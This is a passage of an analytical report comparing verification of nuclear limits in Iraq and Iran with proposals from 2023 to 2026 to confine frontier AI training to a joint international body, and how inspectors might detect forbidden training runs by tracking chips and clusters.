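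The clear limit on missiles helped get Iraq to destroy weapons that it wanted to keep, days before a war in which it could have used them. It is hard to say how much the clarity of the rule contributed, because American and British troops were gathering on Iraq's border, and Blix thought that outside pressure probably explained why inspectors were getting into sites so easily. Iraq made much less progress on anthrax and VX under the same pressure, but the clarity of the missile rule may not explain the difference. Iraq had missiles to hand over, while searchers found no stockpiles of anthrax or VX after the invasion. If there was nothing left to destroy, Iraq could only try to prove that it had destroyed everything in 1991.

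Iraq's clear compliance in destroying al-Samoud 2 missiles did not prevent the war, because the governments that wanted to invade based their case on much worse weapons that they said Iraq was hiding. Destroying missiles could not disprove this claim, which was believable because Iraq had deceived inspectors before 1991 and for several years afterwards. In 2003 two governments went to war largely over violations that inspectors had not found, whereas Fred Iklé had worried that governments would not respond to violations they had detected.

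The governments that doubted Iraq's sincerity were partly right about its intentions. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 but had tried to keep its scientists together, and senior Iraqis assumed that he would restart it once sanctions ended. UNMOVIC (2004) commented that the group had looked into matters well beyond Iraq's obligations under the resolutions, such as how the regime made its decisions. The resolutions prohibited Saddam from working on a bomb but not from wanting one, and they provided for monitoring to continue after Iraq had disarmed, in case he tried again.

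## The dispute over Iran's enrichment, 2002 to 2026

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors were visiting the plant within months, whereas Iraq had hidden its enrichment programme until after a war. For most of the next 23 years governments knew that Iran was enriching uranium and roughly how much it had, but they argued about what the enrichment was for.

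### A lawful plant

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes but does not mention enrichment. Iran says the right covers enrichment, which American officials have denied. The treaty does not forbid peaceful enrichment, and Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich under inspection.

The treaty sets no limit on the enrichment level either, although António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, suggested in December 2026 that it allows about 3 per cent. Iran enriched some uranium to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach bomb grade, but that did not in itself breach the treaty. An accuser had to show that Iran wanted a weapon or had failed to declare something to the IAEA.

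Inspectors found that Iran had tested centrifuges at a site other than Natanz, using uranium that it had imported in 1991 and never declared. This was plainly a breach. Iran's failure to declare Natanz was not clearly one, because the 180-day rule on declaring new plants, which had helped Iraq, still applied to Iran. In November 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei reported that he had no evidence so far linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms-control official, called that conclusion impossible to believe.

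The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors waited almost two more years before it found Iran in non-compliance, on 24 September 2005. Twenty-two states voted in favour, Venezuela voted against, and twelve abstained, including Russia and China. Iran called the finding political, and it had some evidence. In 2004 the Board had learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, but it did not find South Korea in non-compliance. The Board had also known about most of Iran's breaches since 2003, but acted only after Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment, breaking a freeze negotiated with Britain, France and Germany.

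The timing was therefore political, but the breaches did occur. Iran had concealed its effort for 18 years, and it was much larger than South Korea's experiments, which involved a fraction of a gram.

In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. That December, in Resolution 1737, the Council ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment. Under this bright-line rule, every spinning centrifuge was a violation, whatever its purpose, and inspectors at Natanz confirmed several times a year that centrifuges were spinning. The Council responded with a series of sanctions (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*), but Iran kept enriching, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. The argument over purpose continued because governments wanted to know how dangerous the violation was before deciding how far to go to stop it.

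### Evidence about weapons

In November 2011 the IAEA published an annex on what it called the possible military dimensions of Iran's programme. The annex drew on information from more than ten governments and the IAEA's own inspections, which the agency judged credible overall. It described work on very precise detonators, computer models of a nuclear explosion, a steel vessel for explosive tests at the Parchin military site, and a new payload for a missile. The IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out such work under a structured programme before the end of 2003 and that some of it might still be going on.

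Iran called the annex politically motivated, and Russia's foreign ministry accused the agency of politicising known facts. They could cite a leaked American cable from 2009, in which a diplomat described Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's incoming head, as solidly on the American side on every key strategic decision. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, thought the evidence of work after 2004 was thin. Precise detonators also have a few civilian and conventional military uses, and critics suggested that the vessel at Parchin was for making tiny industrial diamonds with explosives.

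The IAEA's final assessment, in December 2015, supported much of the annex. It concluded that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003 and had done some of it later. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and it had no credible sign of any such work after 2009. The Board then ended its consideration of the matter.

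This time opponents of a deal with Iran, mainly in Israel and the U.S. Congress, said the process was political. In July, before anyone knew whether Iran would answer the questions, Iran and the IAEA had agreed on a timetable that ended in December. At Parchin, Iranian staff took the samples while the IAEA monitored them remotely. The agency said that earlier building work there had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. Governments evidently wanted the file closed so that the new agreement could begin. But closing the file did not clear Iran, since the assessment contradicted Iran's claim that it had never worked on weapons.

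### Limits that inspectors could measure

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to accept numerical limits in exchange for relief from sanctions. Inspectors could check the main limits without deciding what Iran intended.

| Subject | Limit | How inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent for 15 years | Instruments on the pipes, and samples |
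| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, containing 203 kg of uranium, for 15 years | Weighing and sampling the cylinders |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type for 10 years, all at Natanz | Counting, with seals on the machines in storage |
| Making centrifuge parts | Only at declared workshops, under watch for 20 years | Cameras and inventories |

The limits worked together to lengthen the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU):

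work = *P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

*P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and *p*, *w* and *f* are their shares of uranium-235. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The assumptions behind the table are that Iran produces this amount in uranium enriched to 90 per cent, leaves waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235 and gets 0.9 SWU a year from each of its 5,060 centrifuges.

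| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 6,100 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | about 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 5 months |
| Enriched to 60% | about 42 kg | 126 SWU | 10 days |

The permitted stockpile was a little over a quarter of the 740 kilograms in the second row. If Iran used all of it and then turned to natural uranium, it would need just under a year, which is close to the American government's estimate. A real plant would need some extra time to rearrange its pipes.

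Inspectors could check these numbers well. The IAEA regularly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the enrichment limits, both before and after President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. When Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, inspectors verified each step within days. Iran announced those steps itself, so this is weak evidence that inspectors would detect hidden violations. In 2016 Iran also twice exceeded the 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and governments disagreed about whether an excess of less than one per cent mattered.

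The agreement still required some judgement. It banned certain work on weapon design, such as computer modelling of a nuclear explosion, and Amano admitted that his inspectors had limited tools for checking this. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the parties could take up to 24 days to settle the matter.

### No centrifuges, or a few thousand

Opponents of the 2015 agreement wanted Iran to have no centrifuges. They applied the 1946 argument about verification to a single country. If Iran may have no centrifuges, a crate of rotors is a violation, whichever plant it was for. Iran also had little economic need for enrichment, since Russia supplied the fuel for its only nuclear power station. The agreement's limits would expire, while a ban could be permanent.

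Supporters of limits replied that if the plants closed, inspectors would lose access and, with it, their baseline figures, such as how many centrifuges the workshops make and how much uranium the mines produce. Iran had also refused to give up enrichment permanently. In March 2005 it proposed to Britain, France and Germany that it start with about 3,000 centrifuges. They turned this down because they wanted none, and eight years later Iran had six times as many.

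Zero enrichment and inspection had worked together earlier, during the freeze of 2004 and 2005. Iran asked to keep 20 centrifuges for research, but the Europeans refused because the freeze covered all enrichment work. Iran then agreed not to run them, and the IAEA put cameras on them. Iran was also voluntarily applying the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access than usual while nothing was being enriched. The arrangement lasted less than a year, mainly because Iran considered it temporary and the Europeans wanted it to be permanent.

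### The consortium of 2025

In the spring of 2025, American and Iranian negotiators, with Oman as mediator, discussed a compromise in which several countries in the region would jointly own an enrichment plant. Reporters most often mentioned Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as possible partners. Iran had suggested something similar in 2005, when President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad invited foreign companies to take part in enrichment in Iran.

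The two governments meant different things by a consortium. According to press accounts of the American offer of 31 May, Iran could keep enriching at a low level for a while, but would have to stop once the joint plant could supply it with fuel. Iran said it could consider a consortium on its own territory, but not as a substitute for its own enrichment. On 2 June Trump wrote that the United States would not allow any enrichment, and two days later Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the demand to stop enriching. Israel attacked before the next round of talks, so the negotiators never worked out who would run the plant.

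The plant's location would have mattered a great deal for verification. If the plant had been outside Iran and Iran had closed its own enrichment plants, any centrifuge in Iran would have been a violation, much as under the 1946 plan. If Iran had hosted the plant and supplied most of the staff, foreign partners would have learned something about its engineers, but Iran would have kept the skills and could have seized the machines. Joint ownership doesn't keep technology secret either. Iran's oldest type of centrifuge descends from designs that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Dutch part of Urenco, a company founded by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands.

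### The finding of June 2025

By then the IAEA was again investigating Iran's past nuclear work. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive on the weapons programme from a Tehran warehouse, and inspectors later found traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared. Iran said Israel had fabricated evidence.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). The text, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns three undeclared sites and Iran's failure to explain the uranium there. The Board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material, which Iran's safeguards agreement makes a sufficient reason for going to the Security Council. It did not find that Iran had diverted material or was building a bomb.

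Iran's foreign ministry and atomic energy body called the resolution "political" and announced a new enrichment site, DW reported. Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), later disputed the finding in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*. He argued that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of "one gram", that the Board had closed the old file in 2015, and that non-compliance requires credible evidence of a breach.

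The point about diversion is accurate but does not answer the charge that Iran had hidden material and then failed to explain it. The 2015 closure is a better argument, since the Board was partly returning to work that had ended by the early 2000s. But the IAEA had since concluded that Iran kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at one of the sites until 2018 and then moved it to an unknown place. The complaint was also not new, since the Board had passed five resolutions since 2020 asking for explanations.

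Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel had been preparing for months, and Benjamin Netanyahu said he had given the order the previous November, but the timing made the finding look like a pretext. Rafael Grossi, who now headed the IAEA, said after the attack that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, so governments had again acted on a broader judgement than inspectors could support.

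The decision to report Iran took much longer. The UK government (2026) explained that the IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but that the Board deferred doing so several times to give Iran a chance to cooperate. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted to report Iran by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, voted against and joined Iran in a statement that the decision risked "politicizing" a technical matter. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the vote "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

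### What inspectors could still see

Iran had already cut inspectors' access in February 2021, after its parliament demanded it in response to American sanctions and the killing of a leading nuclear scientist. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors could no longer visit the workshops that make centrifuge parts, though they could still enter the enrichment plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by Grossi, puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the strikes at 440.9 kilograms, of which inspectors had verified 432.9.

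This record supports the argument that a working plant provides a baseline. More than four years after Iran restricted access, inspectors still knew the size of its most dangerous uranium stock to within about 2 per cent. But they had watched Iran accumulate enough for ten bombs (at about 42 kilograms each) without being able to stop it. Albert Wohlstetter described this problem in 1976. Inspectors had also lost count of the centrifuges. A few hundred of these machines in a tunnel could turn 60 per cent uranium into bomb material within months, so an accurate count of the uranium gives little assurance if nobody knows where the machines are.

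After the strikes the inspectors also lost track of the uranium. The IAEA withdrew its staff for safety, and on 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran then let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, as Grossi acknowledged in IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. In November the Board demanded an account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

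Iran declared its Isfahan enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

Najafi said that the war made access impossible. That was true for a time, and the IAEA accepted that the situation was unprecedented. But the IAEA had offered to examine the plant's design documents at an office in Tehran, which inspectors could do without entering a bombed tunnel. A more convincing reason is that Israel and the United States could use an exact account of the uranium to decide where to strike. Iran came close to saying so in February 2026, when it told the IAEA that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential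 security considerations".

A ban on enrichment was already in place during this period, at least formally. Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 agreement to restore the Security Council's old resolutions, which returned in September 2025. In June 2026 the IAEA's Board reaffirmed Iran's duty to suspend all enrichment, in the resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Russia and China deny that the old resolutions are in force, so governments disagree about whether the ban exists. The IAEA has said that it cannot tell whether Iran is obeying it.

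War and Iran's refusal caused the loss of access, and inspectors would have lost sight of a permitted programme just as quickly, so the loss doesn't refute the case for zero enrichment. But it shows that a ban adds little while inspectors are shut out, because governments worried about the Isfahan plant need to know where it is much more than they need a rule against it. The freeze of 2004 and the inspections before 2021 both depended on Iran's consent, so the better arrangement may be whichever one Iran will keep accepting.

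### Talks and threats in 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva in February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) says they launched no major strikes on nuclear sites that year, but the IAEA recorded damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant.

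A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum between the two governments in June. Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites under the memorandum, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Fighting resumed in July with this disagreement unresolved.

The American demand had meanwhile softened. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, traces it from a refusal of all enrichment in July 2025, through a 20-year suspension in May 2026, to a proposal from Pakistan and Qatar that November. Under that proposal, Iran would enrich uranium on its own soil to no more than 3.67 per cent, the same limit as in 2015, dilute its 60 per cent uranium and readmit inspectors. The report rests on unnamed sources at a Saudi news channel. Iran's foreign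 ministry denied a few days later that it was discussing any nuclear details, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), and on 20 November Araghchi said that enriched uranium must not leave the country.

Late that month, according to Sky News Arabia, Trump told reporters that the United States would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, if it struck again, and that it had seen no real activity there. In early December Guterres proposed allowing Iran limited enrichment in exchange for free shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran was obstructing. Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake* reports that Trump said he was no longer seeking a deal. Since the summer, inspectors had visited only one Iranian nuclear site, the power station at Bushehr.

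## Proposals to confine frontier AI training to one joint body, 2023 to 2026

The demand for zero enrichment applied to Iran alone. Since 2023 several writers have proposed a rule for frontier AI training that would apply to every member state and, in most versions, allow only one joint body to do the training. None of these proposals has become a treaty.

### What each proposal would forbid

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single, highly secure laboratory supported by many states. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition but roughly means a system that can do most work as well as people can. Only MAGIC could lawfully train a model using more than a set amount of computing, and they suggested a limit of 10^24 operations (FLOP). Member states would order cloud-computing firms to block larger runs. In a companion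 paper, *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) added a middle tier. A company could train a fairly large model below the 10^24 limit only if it convinced a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Smaller models would need no permission.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill modelled a joint body on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite system. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold for the ban at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's.

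Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed the strictest rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears human extinction if companies soon build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. They mention a joint project only as one possible condition for lifting the ban, perhaps decades later.

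| Proposal | Who may train above the line | The line | Rule below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues; Miotti) | Only MAGIC | 10^24 FLOP | Proof of safety for larger models, no control of smaller ones |
| "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) | The project, and others with its approval | 10^27 FLOP | No approval needed |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Nobody, apart from authorised exceptions | 10^24 FLOP | Approval needed above 10^22 FLOP |

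The compute threshold affects how hard a violation is to find. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second and cost around $31,000 in 2025. In 90 days at full speed, about 130 of these chips would perform 10^24 operations, and about 130,000 would perform 10^27. Real runs need more chips because they rarely work at full speed. A run just over the MAGIC line of 10^24 might fit in one room with a few million dollars' worth of chips, while one just over the Intelsat line of 10^27 would need several billion dollars' worth. The higher line is probably much easier to police, but it leaves far more training unregulated. The lower line would forbid runs of a size that developers had already completed. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025.

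*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project without a monopoly, in which middle-sized economies would pool their chips, researchers and data to depend less on American and Chinese models. The reasons given are sovereignty and shared costs. Such a project would add another frontier developer without making anyone else's training a violation.

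### Why one body

Hausenloy and colleagues argued that audits of finished models come too late, because a system may become dangerous during training. They wanted constant oversight and the ability to abort a run, which they thought required one central facility. They also expected competition to favour unsafe systems, since safer designs are likely to be less capable. They conceded that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many laboratories would, and considered a network of fewer than ten.

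Forethought puts more weight on gaining time, because a developer with no close rivals could pause for a few months if AI began to improve itself rapidly. It could also protect its models from theft more easily. To stay ahead of outsiders, the project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for more control over how it arrives.

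Scher and colleagues would bar even a joint body from training at that scale today. They argue that no company, regulator or international organization knows how to make a very advanced system reliably pursue human aims. If they are right, a monopoly would still leave one dangerous project, which would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

These arguments resemble the 1946 argument about rivalry and have the same difficulty, which is that members of a joint body may not trust each other. The 1946 consultants proposed spreading the Authority's plants among countries for this reason. Forethought would put half the project's computing power in the United States, give the leaders of every founding member a switch to turn off the data centres, and divide the encrypted model among them.

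### Who makes the detection argument

Few of these reasons concern catching violators. Hausenloy and colleagues come closest when they describe computing power as a physical resource that is easy to detect. They add that cloud firms already track the size of their customers' training runs, so governments would need no new domestic monitoring. But these points would be just as true if large runs were lawful and companies only had to declare them. Tracking by cloud firms also would not cover the most worrying violator, a government that trains a model in its own data centre.

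The 1946 argument appears more clearly in one of the MIRI draft's definitions. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector who found a forbidden training job would therefore not have to decide whether the company wanted superintelligence or a better translation service. Under the 1946 plan, the owner's purpose in running an unauthorised uranium mine would not have mattered either.

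However, this clause supports a ban without giving a reason to create a joint body. Like the 1946 ban on national reactors, it would work equally well without a shared project. These proposals therefore only imply that an international monopoly makes violations easier to detect. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would create monopolies for other reasons and make violations easier to recognize as a side effect.

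Scher and colleagues also argue that numerical limits in general prevent disputes over how to interpret vaguer language. Their example is the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, an awkward precedent because there was a long dispute over whether Soviet tests exceeded it. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, and that the measure may still fail.

### Training outside the agreement

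A treaty binds only the states that join it. In Forethought's plan, China could join but would not be a founding member, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept it as one. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that China has about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75 per cent for the United States. If China stayed out and trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, it would not be violating the treaty, even if inspectors found the data centre and measured the run perfectly.

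The plan therefore gives outsiders a reason to comply. A country is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not trained above the line without permission and has not attacked members, for example with cyber weapons. Countries in good standing would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to the project's models, while other countries would lose all AI-related trade. Whether a country has trained above the line is a factual question, but the treaty also bans "other aggressive action", a term members would have to interpret.

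Members would also vote on who is in good standing and how to enforce the treaty. Both decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States would have at least 52 per cent of the votes, so it could block any action against itself and cross even a clear line without facing a penalty under the treaty. A Chinese diplomat could repeat Gromyko's complaint about an international trust under American control.

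Intelsat had trouble keeping its monopoly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that Intelsat's first agreements did not allow regional satellite systems. The Soviet Union, which was not a member, launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it stayed small. Under new agreements that took effect in 1973, members could set up separate systems by following a procedure, and regional competitors appeared in the 1980s. Intelsat still kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. That might be long enough for AGI if the dangerous period is short, but a frontier model is probably more tempting than a telephone link.

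Scher and colleagues take non-members more seriously, because they think one superintelligence anywhere would threaten everybody. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Their treaty would deny AI chips to non-members. If that failed, members could use sanctions and eventually other means to disrupt a dangerous project. This might work, but the targeted state could object that it had never accepted the rule, and other governments might be slower to support a strike than if it had broken its word.

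### Where the frontier begins

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training it. They limit the amount of computing instead because it is easier to define and measure. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year.

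At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years. After a little more than four years it would take less than 10^22, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no approval. A fixed threshold would therefore allow increasingly capable models to be trained without approval. The draft restricts research on better training methods to slow this trend, and its technical body could propose lower thresholds. The United States and China could each veto these changes, so lowering the threshold would require political agreement.

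The definition of a training run creates another problem. After the main stage of training, developers improve a model with further rounds known as post-training. The draft limits each post-training run on an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on one model would total nine times that amount, and the draft's definitions and training limits do not settle whether such runs count together. Negotiators could probably fix this, but developers would then have an incentive to claim that two models were separate.

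Exceptions also require judgement. The MIRI draft allows its technical body to authorise training runs above the threshold if they are for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or other activities that its director-general considers safe. An unauthorised run would still be a clear breach. But if a company has permission to train a very large medical model, inspectors have to check that it is not training a general one. Inspectors at a licensed uranium mine similarly have to check that the work stays within the licence.

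The rules for the middle tier also vary. In the paper by Scher and colleagues, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site. Another version of the treaty, on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, treats 30 days of silence from the inspecting agency as approval unless the agency asks for more time. Both rules are easy to apply, but the first lets an inspector stop a run by doing nothing, and under the second a run may become lawful because the agency is short of staff.

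Forethought's summary describes a ban on outside frontier training, but its draft treaty would let members train above 10^27 FLOP with the project's approval if they accept oversight to show that the model is not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research. Inspectors would have to assess the model's abilities as it develops and decide how much automation is meaningful, so above that threshold the plan becomes a permit system. Miotti concedes that experts do not yet know how to prove a model safe. Until they do, a regulator who honestly applied the safety test in his middle tier would have to refuse every application.

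### Leaving the agreement

Most writers expect limits on training to end at some point. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asked what should trigger that end. He surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified the conditions for fulfilling its purpose. The agreements mainly provide for states that want to leave early.

Finke compared possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute, partly by how accurately each reflects the real risk and how easily states could verify it. Conditions that are easier to verify tend to reflect the risk less accurately. Everyone can see when a five-year term ends, but its ending is no evidence that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a much better measure of risk, but experts may disagree about whether there has been enough. The original limit has the same problem,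 since the amount of compute is easier to verify than a dangerous ability but is a less accurate measure of the danger.

Scher and colleagues list a global AI project among their conditions. It scored high on verifiability but only medium on accuracy. Finke doubted that states would create such a powerful organisation. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

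Finke recommended a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He chose this period for the case where an outsider acquires enough chips to match the leading states, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

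This exit weakens the line, because a state could gather chips and engineers under the treaty, give notice, and begin a forbidden run four months later, all without a breach. Wohlstetter described a similar route to a bomb in 1976. The notice would at least give other states an unmistakable signal before the training began, but they would probably respond by preparing their own runs.

### Politics in late 2026

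According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. These steps would slow or supervise several developers rather than replace them, as MAGIC would.

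The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had discussed it during trade consultations. Later that week Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on what the Americans call "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

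On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen later that month and to meet again in Miami in December. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

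Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits later, so the dialogue could be an early step towards the treaty they want. But it could equally remain a way for two competitors to avoid misunderstandings. Exchanging test methods is more useful to governments that permit frontier training than to those that forbid it. Neither that exchange nor the incident channel limits the size of training runs, so no run in either country would be a violation.

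## Detecting forbidden AI training

If governments forbade frontier training outside a joint body, inspectors would have to find any unauthorised runs. Satellites cannot photograph a training run, because it is only activity inside chips. Inspectors would therefore look for what a run needs: chips, electricity, a building with enough cooling, and people who know how to train models.

### Counting chips

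Chips are probably the best place to start when looking for forbidden AI training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking them from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. A secret centre may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to use several small ones together for training.

The comparison with uranium works fairly well for AI chips. The consultants of 1946 wanted to control a scarce material that every bomb needed, and advanced AI chips are also scarce and come from a few places. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips also need. Inspectors could log each new chip at the factory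 and follow it to a declared data centre.

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects that inspectors can count. Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so an owner could not remove a chip from the count just by reporting it broken.

The uranium precedent is also a warning, because prospectors later found ore where nobody had expected it. China already has its own growing chip industry, and many chips have already left the factory. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors found 99 per cent of the lower figure, 1,000 chips would still be missing. At half their full speed, those chips could perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run, in a little over three weeks.

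Inspectors could begin counting declared chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it messages, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and current chips probably do not protect their keys well enough against a determined government.

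### How small a cluster inspectors can find

The MIRI draft requires states to keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared building that inspectors can enter. An undeclared cluster of 20 H100s is itself a breach, whatever its owner uses it for, so inspectors do not have to catch a forbidden training run in progress.

The table combines what Scher and colleagues say about finding clusters with the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP at half its full speed. The power figures cover only the chips, at 700 watts each.

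| H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find | When the plan expects to have them registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 6 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 2 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 23 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 8 months | Perhaps quite difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 4 years | Very difficult | Within about two years |

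A cluster of 10,000 chips usually needs a large building with its own electrical substation, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody had converted one into a data center. These methods help much less at around 1,000 chips and hardly at all at 100. For small clusters, inspectors would depend on sales records, evidence from the black market and informants.

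One article of the draft gives states 120 days to find and declare all small clusters, but the estimate in an appendix is about two years. An honest government could therefore be in breach on day 121 because a university had forgotten about a rack of 20 chips.

### Sixteen chips and four years

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because hobbyists rarely own that many, since they cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also wanted unmonitored clusters to be too slow for a forbidden run. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them perform

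16 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second

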